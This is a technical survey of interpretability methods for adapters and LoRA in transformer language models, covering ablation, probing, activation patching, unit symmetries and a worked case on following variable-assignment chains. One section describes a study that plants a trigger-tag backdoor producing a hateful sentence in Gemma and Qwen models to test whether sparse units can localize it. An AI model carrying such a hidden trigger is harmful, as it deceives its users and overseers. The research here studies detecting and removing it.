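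Removing one adapter at a time can also miss an adapter's contribution when another adapter does the same job. In a hypothetical example, a model scores 80 with all its adapters, 79 with either the layer-5 or the layer-6 adapter removed, and 55 with both removed. Each adapter looks unnecessary because the other compensates, so it is worth also removing neighbouring adapters together.

It also helps to replace the adapter's write with its average over many inputs. Some adapters may add nearly the same vector to every token, which shifts the states into a range that the later layers were trained on. Averaging keeps this shift, which zeroing would remove. If the score holds with averaging but drops with zeroing, the task needs the shift rather than a response to the particular program.

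Houlsby and colleagues ran early ablations of this kind. AdapterDrop (Rücklé et al., 2021) removes adapters from the lower layers to save computation, with limited loss of performance.

### Language adapters in a 24-layer decoder

The most thorough study of this type is *The Hidden Space of Transformer Language Adapters* (Alabi, Mosbach and colleagues, 2024), which used natural languages. They trained a 24-layer decoder on English, froze its layers, and trained bottleneck adapters for German, French, Hebrew and Arabic. The hidden state had 1,024 dimensions and the bottleneck had 64. They also retrained the input and output embeddings, so some of the adaptation to each new language happened outside the adapters.

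One study zeroed each adapter on its own and every run of consecutive adapters, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Removing one adapter usually made little difference, except in the last two layers, where perplexity rose by more than 100 in all four languages. Removing three in a row raised it by up to 25 at most positions for Hebrew and Arabic, and by less than 10 for German and French, which are closer to English. LoRA on the feed-forward blocks gave the same pattern. In multilingual BERT, adapted to four languages it had never seen, removing one adapter again made little difference, and the increases were generally smaller.

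Another experiment by Alabi and colleagues suggests why the last two layers mattered. They multiplied intermediate states by the model's output matrix to see which tokens each state favored. Between the second layer and the last two, few of the top ten tokens belonged to the new language, but in the last two the share rose steeply. The last adapters may therefore have been needed mostly to switch the output from English to the new language. An adapter for clone detection outputs only a yes or no, so it may not depend on its last layers in the same way.

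The writes were also longer in the upper layers, but so were the states they were added to. Without a random vector of the same length as a control, the size of the change could explain some of the jump in perplexity.

Alabi and colleagues then asked whether the adapters used a part of the hidden state that the frozen model did not. They ranked the 1,024 coordinates by how much their averages differed with and without adapters, and trained probes on the top few to tell adapted states from unadapted ones. The probes were highly accurate across layers, and more so for Hebrew and Arabic. They still worked when the earlier adapters stayed on in both cases, which left only a single adapter's effect to detect. Detecting an adapter is therefore easy even in layers where removing it barely affects performance.

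Alabi and colleagues rejected the idea that adapters work in an isolated subspace of the state after zeroing different coordinates of the adapters' writes. If the subspace were isolated, only zeroing the top-ranked coordinates should have raised perplexity. Zeroing those did raise it most, but zeroing random ones, or even the lowest-ranked, also raised it substantially.

This rules out an isolated set of coordinates, but not an isolated subspace. Each adapter writes into at most 64 dimensions, which will normally be at an angle to all 1,024 axes. Zeroing any coordinate then damages what the adapter writes, even if the frozen model never uses those 64 dimensions. A stricter test would remove the column space of U from the frozen model's states on English text. If that did no more harm than removing 64 random dimensions with the same variance, the adapter would be writing into a subspace that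 the frozen model doesn't use.

The main directions of variation in the states provide better evidence against isolation. Alabi and colleagues computed the first two principal components for English words of different parts of speech, and again for German and French words in the adapted models. In almost all layers, matching components had a cosine similarity of about 0.6, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions in 1,024 dimensions. Nouns and verbs also formed similar groups in all three languages. The adapted states kept much of the structure that the model learned from English.

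### Removing a probed direction

A probe's weights can also serve as the target of a removal. If w is a direction of length 1 that predicts a property, one removes it from a state h by computing

h′ = h − (w · h) · w

For h = (3, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), w · h is 2.6, so h′ = (3 − 1.56, 1 − 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08), and w · h′ is zero. A probe with weights w now gives every example the same score, but a new probe can often find the property along another direction. So in *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a probe, removed its directions, and trained another on what was left. They repeated this until a new probe beat always guessing the most common label by no more than one point. They then passed the cleaned states to the model's output layer and measured how well the model still did its task.

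They applied this to the last layer of BERT, whose task is to predict words, and removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table gives results for unmasked words, which BERT predicted with about 94 percent accuracy before any directions were removed.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
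| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named entity | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

The model needed part of speech at this point, since removing it hurt performance far more than removing random directions. It didn't need phrase boundaries, although a probe predicted them about 25 points better than guessing. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was only 0.09. Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well, but the phrase boundary result alone shows that a probe can read a property the model doesn't need.

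The method can remove too much, as it did with grammatical relations. Because there are 41 classes, each round removes many directions, and after 18 rounds only 30 of the 768 dimensions remained. Removing random directions did almost as much damage, so the five-point difference is weak evidence about grammar. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. If the removal had deleted only grammatical relations, this should have restored performance, but accuracy only returned to 73.78 percent, compared with 92 to 97 percent for the other properties. Even these figures overstate the recovery, because adding labels and retraining improved accuracy by three to four points when nothing had been removed.

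When BERT predicts a hidden word, as it did in pre-training, removing grammatical relations and removing random directions both leave its accuracy at 4.67 percent, so the comparison can't show whether BERT needs grammatical relations for this task.

The random control matches the number of directions removed, but not how much the states vary along them. A probe may pick directions with far more variance than random ones, so removing the probe's directions may change the states more. A closer control would remove random directions that account for the same amount of variance.

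The method can also remove too little, because it deletes only what a linear probe can find. In the exclusive-or example, a logistic probe found no usable information in the original state, so the procedure could stop without removing anything, even though a later nonlinear layer could still compute the label. Attention in layer 7 can also restore a property removed from a token at layer 6 by copying it from other tokens. Retraining the network to hide the property isn't a reliable alternative, because Ravichander and colleagues found that retraining didn't fully suppress it.

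For an adapted code model, the same experiment would remove, for example, the directions for cyclomatic complexity at layer 8 and then run the later layers and adapters. This would probably also remove information about code length, which is correlated with complexity. If performance falls and supplying the complexity labels doesn't restore it, the task may have needed length.

### Activation patching

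Removal leaves the model with a state it would rarely produce by itself. Activation patching avoids some of this by putting in a state from another run. One records a hidden state or a block's output in a source run, starts a target run on different input, replaces the same component with the recorded one, and lets the model finish. The effect is the share of the difference between the runs that the patch makes up:

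gap closed = (patched − target) / (source − target)

If the logit of the correct answer is 5 in the source run, 2 in the target run and 4.4 after patching, the patch closes 80 percent of the gap. The control is to patch in the same component from an unrelated run.

Chen and colleagues used this to find out why their model did better on loops than on the same computation written out line by line. They took pairs of programs that update two variables and copied the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in layers 25 and 26 from the loop version into the written-out version. This closed 82.6 percent of the gap in the correct answer's logit, compared with 29.5 percent for a feed-forward output from a random donor. Copying the attention output of layer 26 closed 10.9 percent.

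The random donor's effect is large enough that not all of the 82.6 percent should count as information about the particular program. The patch corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers, and the random donor corrected none, so closing most of a logit gap often doesn't change the answer. The layers were chosen by analyzing the same pairs, so the effect might be smaller on new pairs.

For an adapter-tuned model, the two runs can be the frozen model and the adapted model reading the same function, both with the trained output layer. Copying the adapted model's layer-6 states for all tokens into the frozen model tests whether the adapters up to layer 6 are enough. If the frozen model now finds the unclosed file, it didn't need the later adapters. Copying the frozen model's layer-6 states into the adapted model tests whether the early adapters were needed. The random donor is a state from the adapted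 model reading another function. If that state works nearly as well, the adapters' general shift of the states matters more than what they computed about this function.

### Trained on attention, felt in the feed-forward blocks

Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, applied such interventions to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 24-layer decoder. They trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on the query, key and value matrices, separately for each of four instruction datasets, including one for code generation. Then they intervened on each attention part and feed-forward block in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's top token changed.

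The feed-forward blocks accounted for 58.4 percent of the total effect and attention for 41.6 percent, although every trained weight was in attention. This is possible because the changed attention outputs enter the residual stream and alter the input to the frozen feed-forward blocks. Within attention, switching off LoRA on the value matrices had the largest effect, about 46 percent of the total for the three kinds of matrix.

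The 58.4 percent is a poor measure of what LoRA changed, because feed-forward blocks contribute to the prediction even without LoRA, and disturbing them disrupts that contribution too. In a separate experiment, Zuo and colleagues replaced a block's output in the adapted model with its output from a run with LoRA switched off, which undoes only the change that LoRA caused. The table gives the feed-forward blocks' percentage share of the effect.

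| Training data | Model without LoRA | LoRA, rank 8 | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English instructions | 58.1 | 62.4 | 62.5 |
| Code generation | 60.0 | 63.8 | 63.0 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 56.2 | 62.5 | 62.2 |

The replacement test confirms that most of LoRA's measured effect passes through the feed-forward blocks, which LoRA never modified. But these blocks' share was already 56 to 60 percent without LoRA, and LoRA added three to six percentage points, so their majority is largely a property of the base model.

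Zuo and colleagues also picked the seven most important layers for each dataset. Only the first three layers were in all four sets. The average overlap between two sets, measured as shared layers divided by all layers in either set, was 39.5 percent. Two random choices of seven from 24 layers would overlap by about 18 percent, so the sets overlapped more than expected by chance but still differed a good deal. The code set included layers 10, 12 and 14, but layers 10 and 12 were also in the set for Dolly, so they are not specific to code.

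As with the feed-forward share, much of the layer ranking existed before training. Zeroing blocks in the frozen model gave a similar order, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.89 across five LoRA configurations.

### LoRA in early, middle or late layers only

Another way to locate a skill is to restrict which layers can learn it. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, trained LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B in an early, middle or late quarter of its 32 layers, or in all of them. They used five synthetic objectives, none of them about code: a new word for a known concept, a new fact, a rule about when to act in a certain way, a causal rule and a procedure with ordered steps.

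The tests measured whether the model could answer direct and rephrased questions about the material, use it in new cases, and avoid using it where it didn't apply. The table gives one measure per objective, in percent, for the region that did well and for another region.

| Objective | Measure | Favored region | Other region | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New word | Learned | Early, 97.2 | Late, 76.3 | 99.7 |
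| New fact | Transferred | Late, 63.1 | Early, 20.4 | 82.0 |
| Rule for acting | Held back correctly | Middle, 85.8 | Late, 64.2 | 89.6 |
| Causal rule | Transferred | Middle, 68.0 | Early, 55.1 | 80.2 |
| Procedure | Transferred | Middle, 62.4 | Early, 33.8 | 68.7 |

Training all layers uses four times as many parameters as training a single region. To offset this advantage, Ramnauth and Scassellati also raised the rank from 8 to 32 for single regions or cut it to 2 for all layers, and the main patterns largely remained. The best region depended on the measure. For the new word, training only the early layers produced a model that held back correctly in 68.0 percent of cases, compared with 39.7 percent for training all layers, but scored 44.3 points lower on transfer.

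The experiment was repeated on four other models. Late layers were better than early ones for transferring facts in all five models, and early layers were better for learning words in four. However, the choice of model explained 34.2 percent of the variation in results, compared with 25.0 percent for the objective, so the best layers for a code task may differ between Llama and Qwen.

The scores show how well the rest of the frozen network could work with changes in each region, which depends on what information has reached those layers and how many layers come after them. The favored region is not necessarily where the model stores the new word or fact, because the researchers chose which layers to change. When they applied LoRA only to the late layers, the model still learned the new word in 76.3 percent of cases, with all the changed weights in those layers.

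Other methods also target different parts of the model. Ramnauth and Scassellati note that ROME, a 2022 technique for editing single facts, changes feed-forward blocks in the middle layers. In their own experiments, however, facts transferred best from LoRA applied to late layers. They describe their results as a map of where interventions work and warn against reading them as evidence of isolated modules.

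Zuo and colleagues chose good layers before any training. In a 36-layer model, they trained LoRA in the 12 layers whose removal most disturbed the frozen model, and reached a perplexity of 12.32. Training 12 random layers gave 16.42, the first 12 gave 14.06, and the last 12 gave 15.00, while training all 36 gave 5.75. Their ranking identified useful layers to train, but it can't have located the new knowledge, because the model hadn't learned it yet.

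## How to read the adapter's own units

A probe takes all 768 numbers of a hidden state as input, and most of their content comes from the frozen model. The adapter's contribution depends on far fewer numbers, such as the 48 in ReLU(D · h) for a bottleneck of 48, or the 8 in A · x for LoRA of rank 8. Without training a probe, a researcher can record these numbers, the adapter's units, over thousands of functions and see which tokens make each one large.

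Each unit has a read direction, its row of D or A, and a write direction, its column of U or B. Labeling a unit makes sense only if the adapter couldn't compute the same function with different units, but a LoRA module usually can.

### LoRA units are arbitrary above rank one

Let M be any invertible r × r matrix, where r is the rank. Then

BA = B(M⁻¹M)A = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

Replacing A with MA and B with BM⁻¹ leaves the module's output the same for every input but changes the units from A · x to M · A · x. In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) conclude that interpreting raw LoRA units is ill-posed.

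Suppose two coordinates of the state describe how a function handles files. x₁ is 1 if the function opens a file and −1 if not, and x₂ is 1 if it closes a file and −1 if not. A rank-2 module has the units x₁ and x₂, with write directions b₁ and b₂. Let M have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The new units are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and their write directions are (b₁ + b₂)/2 and (b₁ − b₂)/2. The last two columns show what happens if a ReLU follows the units.

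| Opens, closes | Original units | Remixed units | LoRA write, either version | ReLU write, original | ReLU write, remixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | b₁ + b₂ | b₁ + b₂ | b₁ + b₂ |
| Yes, no | (1, −1) | (0, 2) | b₁ − b₂ | b₁ | b₁ − b₂ |
| No, yes | (−1, 1) | (0, −2) | b₂ − b₁ | b₂ | 0 |
| No, no | (−1, −1) | (−2, 0) | −b₁ − b₂ | 0 | 0 |

The original and remixed versions are the same LoRA module, but their units indicate different things. In the original, one unit indicates opening a file and the other closing it. In the remixed version, the second unit is positive only when a function leaves a file open, so a researcher might well label it a bug detector. Training produces one of infinitely many equivalent versions, and which one depends partly on the random starting weights.

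Claims about the product BA don't have this problem. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) describes networks that take LoRA weights as input, and calls them GL-invariant if their output stays the same under every such change of units. A claim about what a LoRA module learned should also stay true under these changes. A singular value decomposition of BA gives definite directions when the singular values differ, but they must be orthogonal, and a program's properties need not correspond to orthogonal directions.

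### What the ReLU fixes

With a ReLU, remixing the units changes what the module computes. For example, when a function only closes a file, the original module adds b₂ and the remixed one adds nothing.

Two kinds of change still leave the adapter's output the same. We can reorder the units, or we can multiply a unit's read direction and bias by a positive number c and divide its write direction by c, because ReLU(c · z) = c · ReLU(z). *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks* (Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu, 2020) proves that, apart from degenerate cases, these are the only such changes for networks with one ReLU layer and a single output. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) notes that rescaling generally changes the output for activations such as tanh and sigmoid.

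Because of the rescaling, the size of a unit's activation means nothing by itself. Multiplying it by the length of the unit's write direction gives the length of the vector the unit adds. Rescaling doesn't change this length, so it is the right number for comparing units.

The degenerate cases can occur in an adapter. If two units have the same read direction and bias up to a positive factor, shifting weight between their write directions can leave the output unchanged. Two units with opposite read directions and biases can combine into a linear function, because ReLU(n) − ReLU(−n) = n.

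Units that are active on every input are a more likely problem. The uniqueness proof assumes that any vector can be an input, but an adapter receives only the states that the model produces. Petzka and colleagues point out that the ReLU has no effect on units that are always active, so one can mix them as in LoRA. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) finds the same freedom among units with no negative weights or biases when the inputs are never negative.

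If x₁ and x₂ were 0 or 1 in the example, the ReLU would leave them unchanged. The units x₁ + x₂ and x₂, with write directions b₁ and b₂ − b₁, would then compute the same function as the original units. Two units that are active on nearly every token therefore don't have reliable separate meanings, so one should check how often a unit is active before interpreting it.

Even when the units are fixed, they may not be meaningful. The proof also doesn't cover a second training run, which may learn a slightly different function with entirely different units.

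### Reading a rank-one LoRA

At rank one, M is a single number, so only the unit's scale and sign remain free. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) used this in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* to study what a model learns from reasoning training. They adapted Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a decoder with 64 layers, on 1,000 worked solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They put a rank-one module on each of the four attention matrices and three feed-forward matrices in every layer, which gave 448 units per token. The table compares the result with full fine-tuning.

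| Benchmark | Before training | Rank-one LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 90% |

The modules had less than 0.03 percent as many parameters as the model but recovered 73 to 90 percent of the gain. The 73 percent figure is imprecise because it comes from only 30 AIME questions. The scores correspond to 7, 15 and 18 correct answers, so 17 correct answers instead of 15 would have raised the share to 91 percent.

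To interpret the units, Ward and colleagues collected the 64 passages that activated each one most strongly. A language model described what the passages had in common and rated 22 percent of the units as cleanly monosemantic, meaning that a single specific description fitted all the examples. It rated ordinary feed-forward neurons from the original model as monosemantic about as often. The LoRA units responded more often than those neurons to mathematical symbols, answers and reasoning phrases. One was active at the word "Wait", and another at the numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules.

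Ward and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 units together. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and reconstructs each input as a sum of a few of them. After they removed the inactive features, about 2,000 remained, and the language model rated 62 percent of these as cleanly monosemantic. Much of what the LoRA learned may therefore be easier to describe as combinations of units. However, this dictionary has over four times as many features as the adapter has units, so it can also divide the same activity into narrower pieces that are easier to describe.

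There is weaker evidence that individual units affect the output as their labels suggest. Zeroing modules had the largest effect in layers 44 to 46 and 62, and the feed-forward modules mattered more than the attention modules. But when the researchers tried to steer the model by increasing the activation of single units, they needed more than 50 times the normal activation to produce a noticeable effect, and the model then tended to backtrack regardless of which unit they had chosen. They call these results inconclusive.

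### TopKLoRA

Masiak and colleagues object that fixing the units by using only one per matrix makes them harder to interpret. Because a single direction must carry everything the module learns, they call its activations "polysemantic by construction", meaning responsive to several unrelated things. They cite Ward and colleagues' finding that the units are no more monosemantic than neurons. This doesn't show that rank one is the cause, because neurons are also polysemantic without being limited to one per matrix. The much better results with the sparse autoencoder fit the objection more closely.

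Their alternative, TopKLoRA, has many units but uses only a few for each token:

write = (α / r) · B · TopK(ReLU(A · x))

TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero, and α is a fixed scaling constant. If the activations are 3, 0, 1.2 and 0.4 and k = 2, the module keeps 3 and 1.2 and drops 0.4. In most of the Gemma experiments, r was 64 and k was 8. Rescaling one unit could change which units are selected, so in general the units can only be reordered or all rescaled by the same factor. The module trains on the task itself and doesn't have to reconstruct anything.

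Masiak and colleagues tested it by planting a backdoor, a behavior that a particular input triggers. They fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen models on 10,000 ordinary instructions plus 500 with a trigger tag, for which the target output was a repeated hateful sentence. To find the units responsible, they ranked all units by estimated effect and tested increasingly large sets from the top of the ranking. A set passed if zeroing it eliminated the backdoor on all 1,000 test prompts and keeping only that set preserved the backdoor to within two standard errors.

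The table gives medians over five seeds. The last two columns show how often the backdoor still worked after the researchers zeroed a random set of units the same size as the set that passed.

| Model, layers adapted | Units needed, ordinary LoRA | Units needed, TopKLoRA | Backdoor after random removal, ordinary LoRA | Backdoor after random removal, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, one | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0% | 97% |
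| Gemma 2B, nine | 69.4% | 7.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B, all | 41.2% | 3.4% | 80% | 100% |
| Qwen 1.5B, one | 96.9% | 68.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 1.5B, nine | 90.7% | 22.7% | 0% | 92% |
| Qwen 1.5B, all | 58.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 100% |

The TopKLoRA sets were smaller in every seed-matched pair. In five of the six settings, the random sets had little effect, so the result depended on which units were selected. But with one adapted layer in the Qwen model, even TopKLoRA needed two thirds of its units, and a random set of that size also removed the backdoor.

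Some of ordinary LoRA's disadvantage may come from the measurement. Its units are arbitrary, so how many of them one has to remove depends on which equivalent version of the module training happened to produce. A different choice of M might concentrate the backdoor in fewer units without changing the module.

A further experiment tested the search on models where the units trained on the backdoor were known. During training, the backdoor examples updated only the first 8 units of each module, or 12.5 percent of all units. Over three seeds, a median of 98 percent of the units the search found were in this group. In models trained without the restriction, the overlap was 11 percent, about what chance would give.

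The same experiment showed that the answer isn't unique, so finding one set of units that passes both tests doesn't rule out others. Across 11 models with planted groups of various sizes, keeping the whole group preserved the backdoor in only two, but keeping some smaller set within the group preserved it in all 11. Some of the planted units therefore suppress the behavior that others produce.

This study treated individual units as unlabeled parts of a circuit and didn't interpret them, despite the method's name. The search also required knowing the trigger in advance. The results show that sparse units can isolate a behavior, but not that each unit has one meaning.

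### Thousands of ReLU units beside each feed-forward block

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) combined labeled units with a causal test in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. They placed wide ReLU adapters, with 8,192 units per layer, in parallel with the feed-forward blocks of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained the adapters to imitate DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and used the reasoning model's attention weights. An activity penalty kept nearly all the units at zero for any given token.

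In their interpretability test, a language model described a unit from examples, then used the description to predict where else the unit would be active. The adapter's units scored 0.82 to 0.84 on their strongest activations, compared with 0.80 for ordinary neurons and 0.50 for chance. On a uniform sample of their activations, they scored 0.69 to 0.73. Labels based only on the strongest activations, like those of Ward and colleagues, may therefore describe a unit's usual behavior less well than they seem to.

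Hu and colleagues also used the write directions to find units that made hesitation words such as "wait" more likely. They added units that responded to fixed positions in the prompt's formatting, for a total of 5,623 units, or 2.5 percent of all units. Removing them cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of the answers. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks. Changing 50,000 random units had a smaller effect. In this case, the labels identified units that the behavior depended on.

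### Dictionaries trained on the base model

Some models have published dictionaries of labeled features, which an auditor might hope to use on an adapted version. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) tested how well such dictionaries represent what LoRA changes. The study trained LoRA modules of ranks 4 to 32 on the attention matrices of Gemma-2-9B, using general instructions. At six layers, it subtracted the base model's state from the adapted model's and passed the difference through Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders trained on the base model.

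The reconstruction error, divided by the length of the difference, was between 1.13 and 2.46. The dictionaries therefore did worse than reconstructing every difference as zero, which would give an error of 1. New dictionaries trained on the differences had errors of 0.34 to 0.65 on held-out text.

Prasanth K concludes that tools built for the base model may miss what an adapter contributes. But Gemma Scope's sparse autoencoders were built to reconstruct full states, and the experiment applied them to differences between states. They include constant offsets suited to their training data, so they may return a substantial vector even when the difference is zero. Those offsets would matter most where the differences are short. The errors were indeed largest at layer 5, where the differences had an average length of about 20, and mostly smaller at layer 38, where the average was about 330.

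The study didn't measure how well the dictionaries reconstruct the adapted model's full states, which are what an auditor would normally give them. The dictionaries might do nearly as well as on the base model, because the two models' states were very similar, scoring at least 0.935, where 1 means identical up to rotation and overall scale. Good reconstruction would still not be enough for an audit, since an adapter's change could be smaller than the dictionary's usual error. A more informative test would reconstruct the base and adapted states separately and compare the difference between the reconstructions with the true difference.

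The new dictionaries' features also had little in common with those in Gemma Scope. The average new feature had a cosine similarity of 0.071 with its closest match. Prasanth K compares this with an expected value of zero for random directions, but the closest of 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.066. The match is therefore hardly better than chance. The adapter may have created new directions, or many of the new features may have stayed close to their random starting points. The study doesn't compare two dictionaries trained separately on the base model, which would help to separate these explanations.

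It also used only one seed, and the adapted models gave the same outputs as the base model on its test prompts, which ruled out a causal test. The results give an auditor reason to check a base dictionary before relying on it, and to train another on the differences between the base and adapted models if the first misses them, but they don't establish that the base dictionary fails on adapted models.

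### Code tasks and ordinary bottleneck adapters

None of these studies read the units of an adapter trained on a code task. Ward and colleagues tested mainly mathematics, and Masiak and colleagues tested a backdoor in general instructions. Hu and colleagues classed 37 percent of their units as responding to technical content in mathematics, science and code, but gave no separate figure for code. A fifth of the prompts Prasanth K used to collect states were about coding, but the results aren't broken down by topic.

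The ordinary ReLU bottleneck adapter is also missing. TopKLoRA and the wide adapters have a ReLU, but they also force most units to be inactive, which a bottleneck adapter does not. Its ReLU may fix the units but leave many of them responding to a mixture of things, as ordinary neurons do.

Existing code adapters have few enough units to check. The ones Wang and colleagues trained for code search have only 3,072 units in a 12-layer model. If a unit seems to detect open files, one could test that label on functions where `open` is only a variable name or appears in a comment. One could then zero the unit and compare the drop in performance with the drop from zeroing random units whose output vectors have similar length.

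## A full worked case: one small adapter and chains of variable assignments

In *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) used probes, attention scores and interventions on the same adapted model. Their adapter is a rank-8 linear edit of the residual stream at a single layer, rather than a bottleneck with a ReLU, and it is trained on synthetic programs. Both the adapter and the task are therefore simpler than in most studies of code models.

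### The module and the task

For each token separately, the module replaces the state h at the input of one layer with

s · h + B · A · h

The matrix A projects h down to eight numbers, B projects them back up, and s is a single trained number, which ended at 1.0006 in the main run. Most experiments used Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer decoder with a hidden size of 4,096. A and B have 32,768 weights each, so with s the adapter has 65,537 trained parameters, less than 0.01 percent of the model.

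LoRA usually modifies a weight matrix, but this adapter edits the residual stream, which has no weights of its own. *ReFT* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of edit DiReFT and describes it as LoRA applied directly to hidden states. The low rank confines the edit to eight dimensions but doesn't limit how far it moves the state. As *LARC* (Zou and Donz, 2026) points out for a module of the same form, multiplying B by a large constant makes the edit longer by the same factor without changing its rank.

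Like LoRA at the matrix it modifies, this linear edit can't by itself make anything readable to a linear probe that wasn't readable before. It also can't move information between tokens, so if one line of a program gains information about another, the model's frozen attention must have moved it there.

Here is a program of the kind the model had to follow:

```
P = lemon
W = cloud
G = W
H = P
J = H
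Q = G
print(J)
Output:
```

The correct next token is `lemon`. The program contains two chains of three lines each. Each chain starts with a root line that assigns a noun, and every later line copies a variable from its parent. For example, `H = P` is the parent of `J = H`. Jin and colleagues drew the names, the nouns and the queried chain at random.

They scored answers in two ways. Exact accuracy requires the correct noun to rank first among all tokens in the vocabulary. Choice accuracy compares only the chains' root nouns, so guessing gives 50 percent with two chains and 33 percent with three.

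### From 15.5 to 99 percent

Without the module, language models can follow only very short chains. Jin and colleagues define a model's reach as the longest chain it follows with at least 80 percent choice accuracy, interpolating between lengths. Across thirteen base models, reach was between 1.4 and 3.6 lines. With three chains, Qwen3-8B's choice accuracy fell from 83.5 percent at three lines to 54 percent at four and 41.5 percent at five.

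They then put the module at the input of layer 14, counting from zero, and trained it on 1,200 batches of 16 two-chain programs, with up to 20 lines per chain. Exact accuracy on 24-line chains rose from 15.5 to 99 percent (198 of 200 programs). Runs with three training seeds scored between 94.7 and 97.5 percent on other samples. Accuracy fell to 76.5 percent when the two chains were interleaved at random instead of advancing together, and adding a third chain reduced it to 58 percent at 16 lines.

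The starting score of 15.5 percent is well below the 50 percent expected from naming either root at random. The frozen model often ranked some other token first, so part of the improvement came from learning to answer with a root noun. The size of this part can be roughly estimated from the same module at layer 26, which learned the answer format but chose between the chains almost at random. The table gives exact accuracy on 24-line chains in a separate comparison.

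| Change to Qwen3-8B | Layer | Exact accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.5 |
| Linear edit | 26 | 54.5 |
| Linear edit | 14 | 96.5 |
| LoRA on the layer's seven weight matrices | 14 | 90.0 |
| Rank-8 edit with a nonlinearity | 14 | 79.0 |

Of the 79 points gained at layer 14, about 37 could therefore come from the format and 42 from following the chain.

The edit in the last row resembles a bottleneck adapter, with a smooth activation function similar to ReLU between its two projections. A version that applies the edit three times in a row reached 94 percent. The improvement evidently doesn't require a linear edit, but Jin and colleagues traced the internal computation only for the linear version.

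### Which chain each line belongs to

To see how far the model had followed the chains at each layer, they trained linear probes to predict which of two chains a line belongs to. Each probe's input was the model's hidden state at the variable to the right of the equals sign. They trained the probes on 450 programs and tested them on 150, with sixteen lines per chain. They counted a line as readable if the probe reached 75 percent accuracy, and their main measure was how far down the chain every line stayed readable.

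In the frozen model, this measure was at line 3 at layer 15, reached line 4 at layer 17, and went no further. With the adapter, it was also at line 3 at layer 15, but then rose to line 5 at layer 16 and line 16 at layer 22. Jin and colleagues call this advance a relay. With 150 test programs, the standard error at 75 percent accuracy is about 3.5 points, so the furthest readable line could easily be off by one, but sampling error can't explain a difference of twelve lines. When the chains were interleaved, ten lines were readable by layer 21.

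They used activation patching to check whether these states affect the answer. They redirected an early line to the other chain, which changed the correct answer, and then restored the original state at one position at a time. In successive layers, the original answer came back when they restored the state on later and later lines. Restoring it at the query also began to work at layer 23, and recovered more than half of the effect from layer 25 onward. The probes and the patching therefore place the computation in the same layers.

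The relay transmits which chain a line belongs to, but not the noun itself. Patching the frozen model showed that the noun's effect stayed at the root line until near layer 32, where it moved to the query. The model seems to locate the noun first and retrieve it later.

### Attention further up the chain

Jin and colleagues next measured how far up its own chain a line attends. For each number of steps, they took the attention from a line's right-hand variable to the line that many steps up its chain and subtracted the attention to the corresponding line of the other chain. This removes any general preference for nearby lines. They used half of the programs to choose heads and the rest to score them.

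In the frozen model, only attention to the parent line consistently distinguished the two chains. With the adapter, attention reached further in each successive part of the middle layers. In the table, a distance counts as reached if the difference in attention is at least 0.1.

| Layer | Furthest readable line | Lines gained | Distance attention reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 17 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
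| 18 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 19 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 20 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| 21 | 13 | 4 | 6 |
| 22 | 16 | 3 | 7 |

After layer 20, for example, the first nine lines contain information about which chain they belong to. In layer 21, line 13 can get this information from line 9, four steps up its chain. No layer passed the information further along a chain than its attention reached, as expected if attention carries it.

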